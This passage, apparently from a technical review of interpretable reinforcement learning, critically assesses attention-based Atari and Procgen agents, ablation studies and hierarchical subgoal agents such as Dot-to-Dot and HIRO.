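In Seaquest, where the player's submarine shoots at fish and other enemies, only the attention agent learned to play well. It hardly improved on random play in Chopper Command, Battle Zone, Tennis (0.7%) and Kangaroo (0.6%), although the feedforward agent beat the human reference player in all four.

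These failures puzzled the reviewers at NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. One argued that the agent should always do at least as well as a baseline, because it could spread its attention evenly over the image. Mott and colleagues answered, in a reply published with the reviews, that doing so blurs the whole image into one average. This happens in the four-cell row, where a weight of 0.25 on each cell makes the content entry and the position entry both 0.25 wherever the ball is. Spreading attention evenly is therefore about the worst the agent can do.

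The reply also suggests that attention makes it harder to learn which part of the image led to a reward, because the agent must already be looking at the right place. This follows from the formula for the answer, which multiplies each cell's value by its weight, so the correction that training makes through a cell is scaled by the same weight. With equal weights on 540 cells, each cell receives less than 0.2% of the correction it would get if it had all the attention. An agent that happens to look at the right object early on learns about it quickly, while one that looks elsewhere may keep doing so. In that case training doesn't find a good policy even though the bottleneck permits one, as with the two-state problem of DeWeese and Qu. This could plausibly explain the results on Chopper Command and Battle Zone, though Mott and colleagues did not test it.

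### What the top-down queries add

To find out whether the queries need to come from the LSTM, Mott and colleagues trained two variants of the agent on seven games for two billion steps. In the *fixed-query* variant, training sets the queries, but they stay the same at every step of every game. The *key-norm* variant has no queries and gives more weight to cells with larger keys. In both, the vision network alone determines the map, so the attention is bottom-up. (Because the vision network has its own memory, the map can still depend a little on earlier images.)

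| Game | Top-down | Key norm | Fixed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 3512.8% | 2395.2% | 1798.1% |
| Berzerk | 1153.9% | 334.1% | 285.3% |
| Amidar | 903.6% | 547.5% | 225.7% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 126.4% | 88.0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 199.6% | 198.4% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.5% | 274.8% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 49.4% | 1435.9% |

The median is 541.1% with top-down queries, 274.7% with fixed queries and 274.5% with key norms. The means are 975.5%, 615.2% and 561.0%, respectively. Mott and colleagues report a significant drop in six of the seven games when they removed the top-down queries, but their table shows a drop in five, because Enduro is a tie. All the agents trained only on Enduro, including both baselines, scored about 275%, which looks like a ceiling. Both bottom-up medians are Enduro scores, so the medians again compare different games. The difference is still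 large in the five games with a drop, where the top-down agent scored between 1.5 and 6 times as high as either variant.

Seaquest is the exception. Mott and colleagues explain that its enemies appear in a very regular pattern, so the agent has little need to adjust its attention from moment to moment. That would account for the fixed-query agent's 1435.9%, but not for the key-norm agent's 49.4%, which is nearly as bad as the top-down agent's 28.2%.

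In the main comparison, the attention agent had beaten the feedforward baseline in six of these seven games and tied in Enduro. The ablation includes none of the 26 games in which attention trailed, so it can't show whether top-down queries caused the lower scores there or whether a bottom-up map would have avoided them. Both bottom-up variants also outscored the feedforward baseline in five of the seven games, so some of the attention agent's advantage in these games probably comes from parts of its design other than top-down queries.

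A NeurIPS reviewer also objected that top-down queries differ from fixed ones in two ways, since they can depend on what the agent is trying to do and can change from step to step. The reviewer proposed a control with a separate learned map for each time step, which would change over time but ignore the agent's state. According to the reply, the bottom-up maps can already change over time because the ConvLSTM has a memory. But that memory spreads only from each cell to its neighbours, so it can't carry information across the screen as quickly as the LSTM can. This is a reasonable argument that task-level information matters, but it doesn't replace the experiment, and the meta-reviewer asked for some of the experiments the reviewer had proposed.

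### How fair the comparison was

The recurrent baseline is the closer comparison for the attention agent, because both have a memory and the feedforward baseline has none, but it performed very badly. In 11 games it scored below 10% while the feedforward baseline scored above 100%. In Pong, one of the easier Atari games, it scored 2.0% and the feedforward baseline 118.1%. The recurrent agent has the same vision network as the feedforward agent plus an LSTM, so it should be able to ignore its memory and play about as well. Its low scores therefore suggest that its training failed, so the attention agent's 37 wins against it are weak evidence about the effect of attention.

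That leaves the feedforward baseline, which differs from the attention agent in several ways. The attention agent has two memories, so a win over the baseline may have nothing to do with the bottleneck. But its vision network is much simpler, which may have held it back. It has two convolutional layers before the ConvLSTM according to the appendix, or three according to the main text. Experiments that add attention to an otherwise unchanged agent can separate these causes better.

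Mott and colleagues chose the attention agent's *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that stay fixed during training, by trying several combinations on six games: Battle Zone, Boxing, Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Star Gunner. They kept the combination that did best in the most games. They describe no such search for the baselines. This favours the attention agent, perhaps in all 57 games, but it doesn't seem to have distorted the count. Without the six games, the attention agent is ahead in 23, behind in 24 and level in 4. The agent also failed completely in Battle Zone, even though that was one of the six.

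The paper also doesn't report how many random seeds each score is based on or how much the scores varied. This omission seems to matter a great deal, because the top-down agent scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main comparison and 28.2% in the ablation. A difference in training time may explain part of the gap, since the main comparison has the higher score in all seven games, but in the other six the ratio is never more than 1.6. Random variation should partly even out over 57 games, so the overall count is more reliable than the result for any single game. One score each is too little evidence for firm conclusions about Seaquest or Battle Zone.

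### Does the agent use what the map shows?

The maps weight everything the LSTM receives from the image, so they help show how the agent plays. Mott and colleagues watched recordings with the maps laid over the screen and found that the agent mostly attends to the player's character, enemies, useful items and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, one of the maps runs along the corridors ahead of the player, apparently to check them for enemies. In Space Invaders, two bright spots follow the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moves away when a bullet crosses one of them. The researchers call such spots *trip wires*.

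Mott and colleagues could also tell why a cell had a high weight, because each score is the sum of a content part, from the learned numbers in the key, and a position part, from the spatial basis. In the racing game Enduro, one query scans the horizon using both parts and switches to content once it detects a car. Another uses position to attend to the road just in front of the player. These interpretations rest on what the researchers saw in the recordings, so they also tested the maps in three other ways.

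The first test, in Seaquest, added a fish at the left edge of the image at the start of an episode, where no fish ever appears during training. The fish was only pasted into the image, so shots couldn't destroy it. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away, then turned back and fired again when the fish was still there. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits the design with better generalisation to unseen game configurations, and this test is the original paper's direct evidence for that. The evidence is thin. The agent recognised a familiar enemy in an unfamiliar place, but an agent without attention might well do the same, and the paper doesn't report that comparison or measure the return in a changed game.

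In a more quantitative test, Mott and colleagues took a trained agent's maps, set every weight below a tenth of its map's largest weight to zero, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. In the four-cell row, this would delete the three weights of 0.04 and raise the 0.87 to 1. If the agent relied on information from the dark areas of the map, its score should fall. Over 15 runs per setting, the agent kept 88% ± 11% of its score in Breakout, 89% ± 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, 116% ± 29% in Seaquest and 98% ± 12% in Space Invaders. The agent may lose about a tenth of its score in some games, but most of the information it uses clearly comes from the bright cells.

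The map shows which cells the agent takes information from, but only roughly where on the screen that information came from. Given the filter sizes in the appendix, the description of one cell depends on a square of about 36 × 36 pixels in the current image. Through the ConvLSTM it also depends on earlier images, and the area it depends on grows by one cell in every direction with each step back in time. A cell can therefore contain information about an object that was somewhere else a few steps ago.

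The last test compared the attention maps with the blur-based kind of post hoc map. Mott and colleagues let a trained agent play for more than 200 frames, blurred the final image X at one point after another, and measured the change in the action probabilities π:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(X'_{i,j}) - \pi(X) \rVert^2$$

Here X′ is the image with a blur at point (*i*, *j*). They did the same for the value estimate. In Ms. Pac-Man, the points that affected the attention agent's action matched one of its attention maps, and the points that affected its value estimate matched another, which reached further ahead along the paths. The feedforward agent's value estimate depended mostly on the displayed score. Because the two methods are independent, their agreement on the attention agent supports its attention maps, although researchers have since questioned how far blur-based maps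 can be trusted.

*Pay Attention to What and Where* (2025) proposes a rival attention design for Atari and compares it with the agent of Mott and colleagues, which it calls S3TA. It describes some of S3TA's maps in Atlantis and James Bond as random and uninterpretable. Its explanation is that convolutional layers blur the correspondence between cells and places on the screen, which fits the calculation above. However, the researchers judged the maps by eye and had a competing method.

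### Later re-implementations

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 57-game comparison. Lovering rebuilt the agent for a reproducibility challenge (*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) and released the code, but he reported no scores in his account of the project. The most informative later test is by Carvalho and colleagues, who used the attention agent as a baseline for their own design, FARM, in environments other than Atari. They consulted the original researchers, gave all the agents a similar number of weights and the same kind of residual network, and ran 3 to 10 seeds. They tuned most of the training settings on a plain LSTM agent to avoid favouring FARM.

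In *Ballet*, the agent watches several dancers perform one after another and then has to walk to the dancer whose dance an instruction describes. After two billion frames, neither the attention agent nor the LSTM agent did better than chance. When the dancers performed at the same time, so that the task no longer tested memory, the LSTM agent learned efficiently, while the attention agent learned more slowly and less reliably. In a simulated 3D room, where the task was to put one object on another, the attention agent also learned more slowly than the LSTM agent and began to improve only near the end of training. Judged by sample efficiency in these two tasks, the bottleneck clearly hurts performance.

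In *KeyBox*, the agent walks along a hallway past other objects to fetch a key that matches the colour of a box. Carvalho and colleagues trained on levels 1 to 10 and tested on levels 20 and 30, where the hallway is longer and contains more objects. When the objects were densely packed, the LSTM agent soon overfitted to the training levels, while the attention agent kept improving on the test levels, though it stayed about 20% behind FARM. When the objects were farther apart, the LSTM agent never succeeded in more than 30% of the test episodes, and the attention agent did about as well as FARM on level 30. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that attention helps here because the agent mainly has to ignore the other objects and keep moving forward.

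## Ablations: adding an attention module to an ordinary agent

The attention agent of Mott and colleagues differed from its baselines in too many ways to show how the attention map itself affected performance. An ablation that adds only an attention module to an ordinary agent isolates that effect better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such tests should change one mechanism and keep the environment, seeds, evaluation and tuning budget fixed. If the return then falls, the cause is either the module or chance, and running more seeds usually shows which.

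### Early attention modules

Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, added attention to a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q from the screen. Their agent sees one frame at a time and has an LSTM memory. It divides the screen into a 7 × 7 grid, weights the 49 cells according to their content and the state of the memory, and passes on only the weighted sum. These are the best average scores within five million training steps:

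| Game | DQN | DQN with memory | With memory and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 7,263 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 650 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 197 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 5,356 |

Comparing the last two columns is close to an ablation, although the agent without attention updated its network four times as often. Attention raised the score in four games, but the agent with attention hardly learned Breakout. Sorokin and colleagues suspected they had trained its memory on sequences that were too short. Longer sequences helped a little, but the agent still scored below the plain DQN.

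Choi, Lee and Zhang (2017), in *Multi-focus Attention Network for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured learning speed instead. Their agent had to visit four waypoints in the right order on an 8 × 8 grid. It split the picture into patches and appended each patch's number to its features, so that the weighted sum kept information about position. The agent reached a near-optimal score after 57 epochs with two attention maps and after 95 with one. A DQN without attention took 198 epochs and reached that score in only one of three runs. One of the two maps usually followed the agent and the other the next waypoint. Attention clearly improved sample efficiency here, but this was a toy task in which only the positions of a few objects matter.

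The *region-sensitive module* of Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, keeps information about position in another way. It multiplies each cell's features by a weight and leaves the cells in place instead of summing them. Yang and colleagues added the module to Rainbow, an improved DQN, and compared the result with their own rerun of Rainbow. The module raised the score in seven of eight games and tied in Pong.

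The largest gain was 555%, in Space Invaders, where the agent with the module scored 19,670 and the rerun of Rainbow scored 3,001. But the original Rainbow paper reported 18,789 for that game, which would make the gain only 5%. Yang and colleagues also chose between two formulas for the attention weights depending on the game, an option the baseline did not have. They describe using three seeds for the test episodes but do not mention repeating the training.

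### A module that can leave the image alone

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, ran a more careful ablation. Their baseline is a standard convolutional network without a memory. It turns four grey frames of 84 × 84 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid with 64 numbers per cell, and later layers compute the action from all 3,136 numbers. The new module sits between the grid and these later layers. It computes a score *x* for every cell, converts the score into a weight *w* with a function called SoftPlus, and multiplies all the cell's features *F* by this weight:

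$$w_{i,j} = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{x_{i,j}}\bigr), \qquad F'_{i,j,c} = w_{i,j}\,F_{i,j,c}$$

SoftPlus turns scores of −3, 0 and 3 into weights of 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05. Unlike with softmax, a cell can gain weight without others losing it. If training sets everything in the module to zero, each cell gets a weight of ln 2, about 0.69, and the next layer can scale the features back up. The agent can therefore express every policy that the baseline can, so the module doesn't lower the best performance it can reach. Uniform attention does no harm here, although it blurs the whole image in Mott and colleagues' agent.

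To draw the map, Nikulin and colleagues shade the part of the screen that each cell depends on, with a brightness proportional to the cell's weight, and add up the shading where these parts overlap. In the standard network, each cell depends on a square of 36 × 36 pixels, which is 18% of the screen, so the map is coarse. They call this the *sparse* design. They also built a *dense* design, in which each cell depends on a much smaller area and the map is sharper. The dense design needs so much memory on the graphics processor that they had to add up the weighted features over all cells:

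$$G_c = \sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\,F_{i,j,c}$$

This step, called *sum-pooling*, discards the positions of the cells, as in the row of four cells with a ball.

### Scores on six games

Nikulin and colleagues trained every design with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used the default settings of a public implementation. For each design and game, they trained five agents with different seeds for up to 50 million steps, then tested each on 8,192 new episodes.

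They also rebuilt two of the earlier designs in the same setup. DAQN is Sorokin and colleagues' network without its memory, and RS-PPO is the region-sensitive module trained with PPO.

| Design | Size (million weights) | BeamRider | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.69 | 6949 | 618 | 3808 | 4874 | 1920 | 3867 ± 3627 |
| Sparse module | 1.84 | 6634 | 624 | 5094 | 5421 | 2440 | 9359 ± 13230 |
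| Sparse module, sum-pooling | 0.26 | 3356 | 520 | 1917 | 4317 | 1150 | 1847 ± 773 |
| Dense module, sum-pooling | 0.28 | 866 | 532 | 2114 | 4977 | 1368 | 1549 ± 831 |
| DAQN | 0.13 | 701 | 601 | 2182 | 3111 | 1453 | 2096 ± 1554 |
| RS-PPO | 1.72 | 583 | 605 | 3851 | 3943 | 1670 | 2562 ± 1339 |

The sparse module scores 5% below the baseline in BeamRider and above it in the other five games. Its largest lead, in Space Invaders, is the least reliable. If four of the five agents had averaged 3,000 points and the fifth had scored 35,000, the mean would be 9,400 and the standard deviation 12,800, close to the published figures. A single high-scoring seed could therefore account for the whole lead. When Nikulin and colleagues placed a module after every convolutional layer, the Space Invaders score was 2855 ± 194, below the baseline.

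The gains of 34% in Enduro and 27% in Seaquest are harder to dismiss. But the published spreads combine the results of all five agents, so they appear to mix differences between episodes with differences between seeds, and they don't show how often a gain this large would arise by chance. The Breakout scores provide little evidence either way, because the game effectively ends at 864 points, after the player has cleared the wall twice. When Nikulin and colleagues altered the game so that the wall kept coming back, the trained agents still scored similarly, with 663 for the sparse module and 652 for the baseline.

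The module adds about 150,000 weights to the network, or 9%, but this is unlikely to explain the gains. A version with smaller filters, which adds only about a ninth as many weights, also outperformed the baseline in five of the six games. The paper claims only that the agent with the module performs about as well as the baseline, so providing the map does not reduce performance, and the data support this.

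### What pooling takes away

Adding sum-pooling to the sparse module lowered the score in all six games, with drops ranging from 17% in Breakout to 80% in Space Invaders. In BeamRider, the score fell from 6634 to 3356. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that scores fall because the agent loses information about where objects are, such as the ball and the paddle in Breakout.

Pooling also removes 1.57 million weights, or 86% of the model, because the next layer receives 64 numbers instead of 3,136. Some of the performance loss may come from this reduction in size. The spatial basis of Mott and colleagues would restore information about position while keeping the network small, so it could separate the two causes, but Nikulin and colleagues didn't try it.

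The Breakout results don't fit their explanation well. Pooling hurt performance least on that game, and DAQN, which also adds up its cells, scored 601 against the baseline's 618. So the sum alone probably doesn't explain why Sorokin and colleagues' agent scored 11. Their agent with a memory but no attention scored only 72, which suggests a problem with the memory or its training.

The dense design scored below the baseline in five of the six games, but sum-pooling, rather than the sharper maps, may account for much of the shortfall. Nikulin and colleagues present the result as a trade-off between the sparse design, which plays well but produces coarse maps, and the dense design, which produces sharp maps but plays worse. However, every dense agent they trained also used sum-pooling, so the fair comparison is with the sparse module with sum-pooling. In that comparison, the dense design scored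 higher in four of the six games and was far behind only in BeamRider, with 866 against 3356.

Nikulin and colleagues also tried to get sharper maps by moving the sparse module to an earlier layer, where each cell depends on a smaller part of the screen. This did not noticeably lower the scores, but it made the maps less coherent.

RS-PPO's result is harder to explain. It keeps the positions of the cells and is almost the same size as the baseline, yet it scored 583 in BeamRider, 8% of the baseline's score. One possible cause is that it normalises its weights to total 1 across 49 cells. The average weight is then only 0.02, so the later layers receive much weaker signals. Nikulin and colleagues tested this by normalising the weights of their own sparse module. The score fell from 5421 to 3409 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2440 to 1161 in Seaquest, but barely changed in BeamRider.

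Yang and colleagues had reported a 51% gain from the same module in BeamRider, but they trained with Rainbow, whereas Nikulin and colleagues used PPO with settings that nobody had tuned for the module. Evidently, a module that is harmless or even helpful with one training method can severely hurt performance with another. The same caution applies to the sparse module, which Nikulin and colleagues tested only with PPO.

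### Do the maps match where people look?

Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with human eye movements from Atari-HEAD, a dataset of 44 hours of gameplay recorded with an eye tracker. It covers all the games they used except BeamRider.

One of their three measures is *normalised scanpath saliency*. It rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the values at the points where people looked. Suppose a map has four pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1 and 5. After rescaling, the bright pixel is 1.73 and the others are each −0.58. If a person looks at the bright pixel three times and at a dim one once, the score is 1.15. A map unrelated to human gaze scores about 0.

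| Game | Sparse module | Sparse, sum-pooling | Dense, sum-pooling | DAQN | RS-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 1.57 | −0.23 | 1.90 | 1.78 |

Four designs each come first in at least one game, and the other two measures give partly different winners. Nikulin and colleagues conclude that no design clearly wins but that all of them beat random maps. The claim about random maps is too generous, since the dense design scores below zero in two of the five games. That design produces the sharpest maps, but a map can be sharp and still highlight the wrong places.

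An earlier comparison looked more encouraging. *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) describes another Q-network with attention. According to Nikulin and colleagues, its maps were much better than two classical models of visual attention at matching the places where people said they would look.

Even a perfect match with human gaze would not establish that a map is faithful, because the measure compares the map with people, not with what the agent does. If a designer replaced an agent's map with a recording of human gaze, it would match very well and reveal nothing about the agent. Conversely, a faithful map of Mott and colleagues' feedforward agent would highlight the displayed score, so it would match human gaze badly if people mostly watch the action.

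The SoftPlus module's attention map also may not be faithful. Because the module restricts nothing, later layers can amplify a cell with a low weight and ignore one with a high weight, so a dark cell on the map may still matter to the decision. This lack of restriction avoids lowering performance but makes the map less informative. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) found that changing a driving agent's reward changes what it attends to, and also treats attention as "representation, not explanation".

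### Sharper maps without pooling

*Pay Attention to What and Where* proposes the Interpretable Feature Extractor, which produces a sharp map and preserves the positions of the cells. Its first layers use non-overlapping filters that divide the screen into a 14 × 14 grid of 6 × 6-pixel squares, so each cell depends only on its own square. The agent computes one softmax weight per cell and multiplies the cell's features by it. An ordinary convolutional network with overlapping filters then processes the weighted grid, because overlapping filters make learning more efficient.

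The researchers built this design into a fast version of Rainbow and trained it on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames. They compared it with the ordinary agent, with an agent whose attention module follows overlapping filters, and with a version that lacks the second network. The paper labels the larger human-normalised scores as medians and the smaller ones as means. The labels are probably swapped, since the mean on Atari is usually far above the median, and this table swaps them back:

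| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 922% | 140% |
| Attention after overlapping filters | 955% | 146% |
| Full design | 944% | 157% |
| Without the second network | 896% | 134% |

The two middle rows compare maps of different sharpness without pooling, a comparison that the dense design of Nikulin and colleagues could not provide. With the sharper map, the mean score falls slightly and the median rises slightly, so sharpness does not seem to have measurably reduced performance. Both agents score a little higher than the ordinary one.

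But these differences are all small, and the paper doesn't report the number of seeds or the spread of results. The researchers ran several experiments on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge because agents sometimes got stuck doing nothing. If the ordinary agent did not get the same number of attempts, the comparison favours the new design.

The paper also claims that its agent beat the agent of Mott and colleagues on six games chosen from the 57. Over all 57 games, Mott and colleagues' agent had far higher mean and median scores, though it had at least four times as much training. The six-game result is therefore weak evidence of which design is better.

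### A controlled test from 2026

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-controlled comparison so far. It used ten games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played 100 levels it had never seen. All the agents had the same convolutional layers and PPO settings, and each score is an average over ten seeds.

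Their plain attention agent uses *self-attention*, in which every cell of the grid has its own query and collects information from the other cells. The sparse agent adds a switch to every link between two cells. When the switch is off, no information flows along that link. A penalty during training pushes the agent to keep only about 5% of all possible paths through the network open. These counts come from the published tables of returns:

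| Comparison | Higher return on training levels | Higher return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attention against no attention | 3 of 10 games | 7 of 10 games |
| Sparse attention against plain attention | 9 of 10 games | 10 of 10 games |
| Sparse attention against no attention | 9 of 10 games | 9 of 10 games |

Some of the differences are within the margin of error, but the top row shows that plain attention made the agent worse in most games on the levels it had trained on and better in most games on new levels. A study that reported only training scores would have concluded that attention hurts performance.

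In Dodgeball, the agent without attention scored 2.19 on new levels, the plain attention agent 3.85 and the sparse agent 10.95. Horsch and colleagues explain that a Dodgeball player needs to consider only its immediate surroundings, so most of the screen is a distraction. A maze requires information from almost the whole screen, and on new mazes the sparse agent scored only 5.41, compared with 4.88 for plain attention. On the training mazes, the sparse agent scored 9.77 and the plain attention agent 5.78. Better generalisation can't explain this gain, because the agents had trained on these mazes. The switches mostly remove options that the plain attention agent has, so the likely cause is a smaller learning gap.

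Removing information did not always help. A third agent, which used a separate network to dim unimportant pixels before the image reached the attention layers, beat plain attention on new levels in only four of the ten games. Horsch and colleagues argue that such a network looks at the whole image to decide what to hide, so it can make mistakes on an unfamiliar level. In the first layer of the sparse agent, each switch depends on only two cells, which leaves less room for such mistakes. In the maps they publish for Dodgeball, the sparse agent attends to the area around the player in both a training level and a new one, while the pixel-dimming agent's map is no longer meaningful in the new one. These maps fit the explanation, but they are single examples that the researchers judged by eye.

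Horsch and colleagues did not tune the settings for each game, and they concede that tuning could narrow the gap between the plain attention agent and the agent without attention. The agent without attention did very badly in some games. On new levels of Leaper, for example, it scored 3.71, while the plain attention agent scored 8.88. The agent without attention scored only 4.11 on the training levels, so it had failed to learn the game, and better settings might have fixed that.

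## Training curves of two-part agents

A two-part agent can show what it is trying to achieve, whereas an attention map shows only where an agent's information comes from. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal every so often, and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. People can read the subgoal if it is a place, or a phrase such as "Get object o" (an example from the survey by Saulières). The subgoal is an intrinsic explanation because the low-level policy receives it as an input.

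### How Dot-to-Dot learns

Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019), in *Dot-to-Dot*, built a two-part agent for simulated robots. In FetchPush, a robot arm with a locked gripper pushes a block to a target on a table. In FetchPickAndPlace, the arm can also grasp the block and lift it to a target in the air. With O for the set of observations, G for the set of goals and A for the set of actions, the two policies are

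$$\pi_1: O \times G \to G, \qquad \pi_0: O \times G \to A$$

The high-level policy π₁ turns an observation and the final goal into a subgoal. The low-level policy π₀ turns an observation and the subgoal into a movement of the gripper. Goals and subgoals are positions for the block, so Beyret and colleagues can draw each subgoal as a green dot that the block should pass through.

Both policies learn by *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), a method for actions that are continuous numbers. DDPG trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q, and another, the actor, to output actions with higher estimated Q. For the high-level policy, the action is the subgoal.

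At first the low-level policy can't push the block far, so a distant subgoal would teach it little. The high-level policy therefore starts by ignoring the final goal *g* and adding random noise to the block's current position *ag*:

$$sg = ag + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma)$$

The learned network gradually replaces the noise. The low-level policy gets a limited number of moves for each subgoal, and then the high-level policy proposes the next one, even if the block hasn't reached the current one. The last subgoal of an episode is always the final goal. Beyret and colleagues found training without this rule inefficient, probably because the agent never attempted the task itself.

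These tasks are hard because an untrained agent gets the same reward almost all the time, whatever it does. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), the report that introduced the tasks, the reward is −1 for every move that leaves the block more than 5 cm from the goal, and 0 otherwise. *Hindsight experience replay* (HER), from the 2017 paper of the same name by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, gets around this by relabelling old episodes. The agent stores each episode, then learns from it again as if the place the block reached had been the goal. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the block responds to them. Beyret and colleagues use relabelling for both policies.

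### One episode of block pushing

An episode of FetchPush lasts 50 moves, or two seconds. Suppose the agent uses one intermediate subgoal and spends 25 moves on each half. In an invented episode from early in training, the block starts at (5, 10) and the final goal is (25, 10), measured in centimetres on the table.

| Moves | Dot | Block at the end | Distance from dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | (11, 13), random noise | (10, 6) | 7.1 cm |
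| 26–50 | (25, 10), final goal | (16, 7) | 9.5 cm |

The block never gets within 5 cm of either dot, so every reward is −1. Relabelling turns the same 50 moves into useful examples. The low-level policy would have succeeded if the first dot had been at (10, 6), so relabelling gives the last few moves of the first half a reward of 0. The whole episode would have succeeded if the final goal had been (16, 7), so the high-level policy learns that a dot at (11, 13) can help get a block from (5, 10) to (16, 7). After many such episodes, the high-level policy can choose a dot for the actual goal.

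The trained agent places the dot roughly halfway between the block and the goal, which here would be near (15, 10). It also places the dot on the tabletop, although the design allows the high-level policy to place it in the air or inside the table. The agent learned to avoid such places because they led to low rewards.

Beyret and colleagues also show people how the agent rates the alternatives. They put the block and the goal at opposite corners of the table, divide the table into a grid, and colour each cell by the critic's value for a subgoal there. After one epoch of training, the values are almost equal everywhere, though slightly higher near the goal. By the end of training, they are clearly higher in a region in the middle. Unlike the dot, this map shows whether the agent had other good options. But the actor chooses the dot and the critic produces the map, so the dot may not fall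 exactly on the highest value.

### The five-seed comparison

Beyret and colleagues compared Dot-to-Dot with two *flat* agents, which have a single policy and no subgoals. One used DDPG with HER and the other used plain DDPG. The researchers trained each agent with five seeds per task and plotted the mean success rate and the 25th-to-75th percentile range. Dot-to-Dot learned slightly slower than the flat HER agent on FetchPush and slightly faster on FetchPickAndPlace. Plain DDPG solved neither task in the time allowed.

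The differences are small, go in opposite directions and come from five seeds, so they give no reason to think that the dots slow learning or speed it up. The dots also shouldn't lower the best return the agent can reach, since the high-level policy can always pass on the final goal as its subgoal, and the low-level policy then acts as a flat agent. However, the test was easy for the two-part design because the table is so small that one intermediate subgoal was enough. Bad subgoals could do more damage in a longer task.

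Plain DDPG's failure is weak evidence that the two-part structure helps, because Dot-to-Dot also has relabelling and plain DDPG doesn't. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already tested a flat DDPG agent on pushing, sliding and lifting with the same robot arm. It solved none of the three tasks until they added relabelling, and then it solved all of them almost perfectly.

A puzzle from the same paper shows why. The agent sees a row of *n* bits and flips one per move, with a reward of −1 per move until the row matches a target. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows, so an agent that explores at random never finds the target and receives only the −1 reward. A DQN solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Beyret and colleagues don't report results for a Dot-to-Dot agent without relabelling, which they would have needed to measure the effect of the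 subgoals separately.

### When the robot misses its subgoal

In the third task, a simulated robot hand with 20 independently controlled joints must turn a block to a given orientation. Beyret and colleagues show an episode in which the hand runs out of time to reach the subgoal, is then given the final orientation as its target, and reaches it. They argue that the subgoal still helped because one side of the block was already facing the right way. This is plausible, but it is a single episode, and nobody checked what the hand would have done without the subgoal.

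As the miss shows, a subgoal is an instruction that the low-level policy can fail to carry out, so a person who treats it as a forecast will sometimes be wrong about where the block goes. The subgoal also leaves out how the fingers will move, which someone working next to the robot might most want to know.

Another gap is why the agent chose a particular subgoal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists interpretable subgoals as an open research opportunity. It notes that methods that pick subgoals from recorded data reveal little about why they pick particular states. The value map in Dot-to-Dot partly explains the choice by showing which alternatives the agent rated lower.

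People don't necessarily learn more from a longer plan. In *DHP* (2025), a manager module splits a task into a tree of subgoals for a worker module to carry out. The manager expands the whole tree during training but only the first branch at test time, so the later steps of the plan don't exist yet. It can also replan about 217 times per second, far too fast for a person to follow if the subgoals keep changing.

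### Does the hierarchy cause the gains?

On harder tasks, two-part agents have often beaten flat ones by a wide margin. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined why, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of the way, or push a small block to a target. The best two-part agent, HIRO, chose a new subgoal every ten steps. Each subgoal was a position given by its *x* and *y* distance from the robot, so people could read it. Over ten million steps and five seeds, HIRO did well while the flat agents made almost no progress.

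Subgoals could make learning easier, because the value of "go two metres left" is easier to estimate than the value of a set of forces on the robot's joints. They could also improve exploration, because a robot that heads for a random place travels further than one that moves its joints at random.

To separate these, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and HIRO's (30%). The shadow agent benefits from HIRO's exploration but never learns about subgoals. It performed about as well as HIRO in three of the tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped corridor, but it needed *multi-step rewards*, where each update adds up the next few rewards instead of using only one. In the ticket-and-gate corridor, three-step rewards would let the first successful episode raise the estimates for the last three moves, to 4.5, 4 and 3.5, instead of only the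 last. A flat agent that had multi-step rewards but lacked HIRO's experience still failed.

Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents better ways to explore:

| Control | How it explores | Where it fell short of HIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Explore & Exploit | One agent learns the task and another learns to reach random places; they take turns controlling the robot | Pushing a block through a maze |
| Switching Ensemble | Five agents all learn the task and take turns at random | Pushing an obstacle aside |

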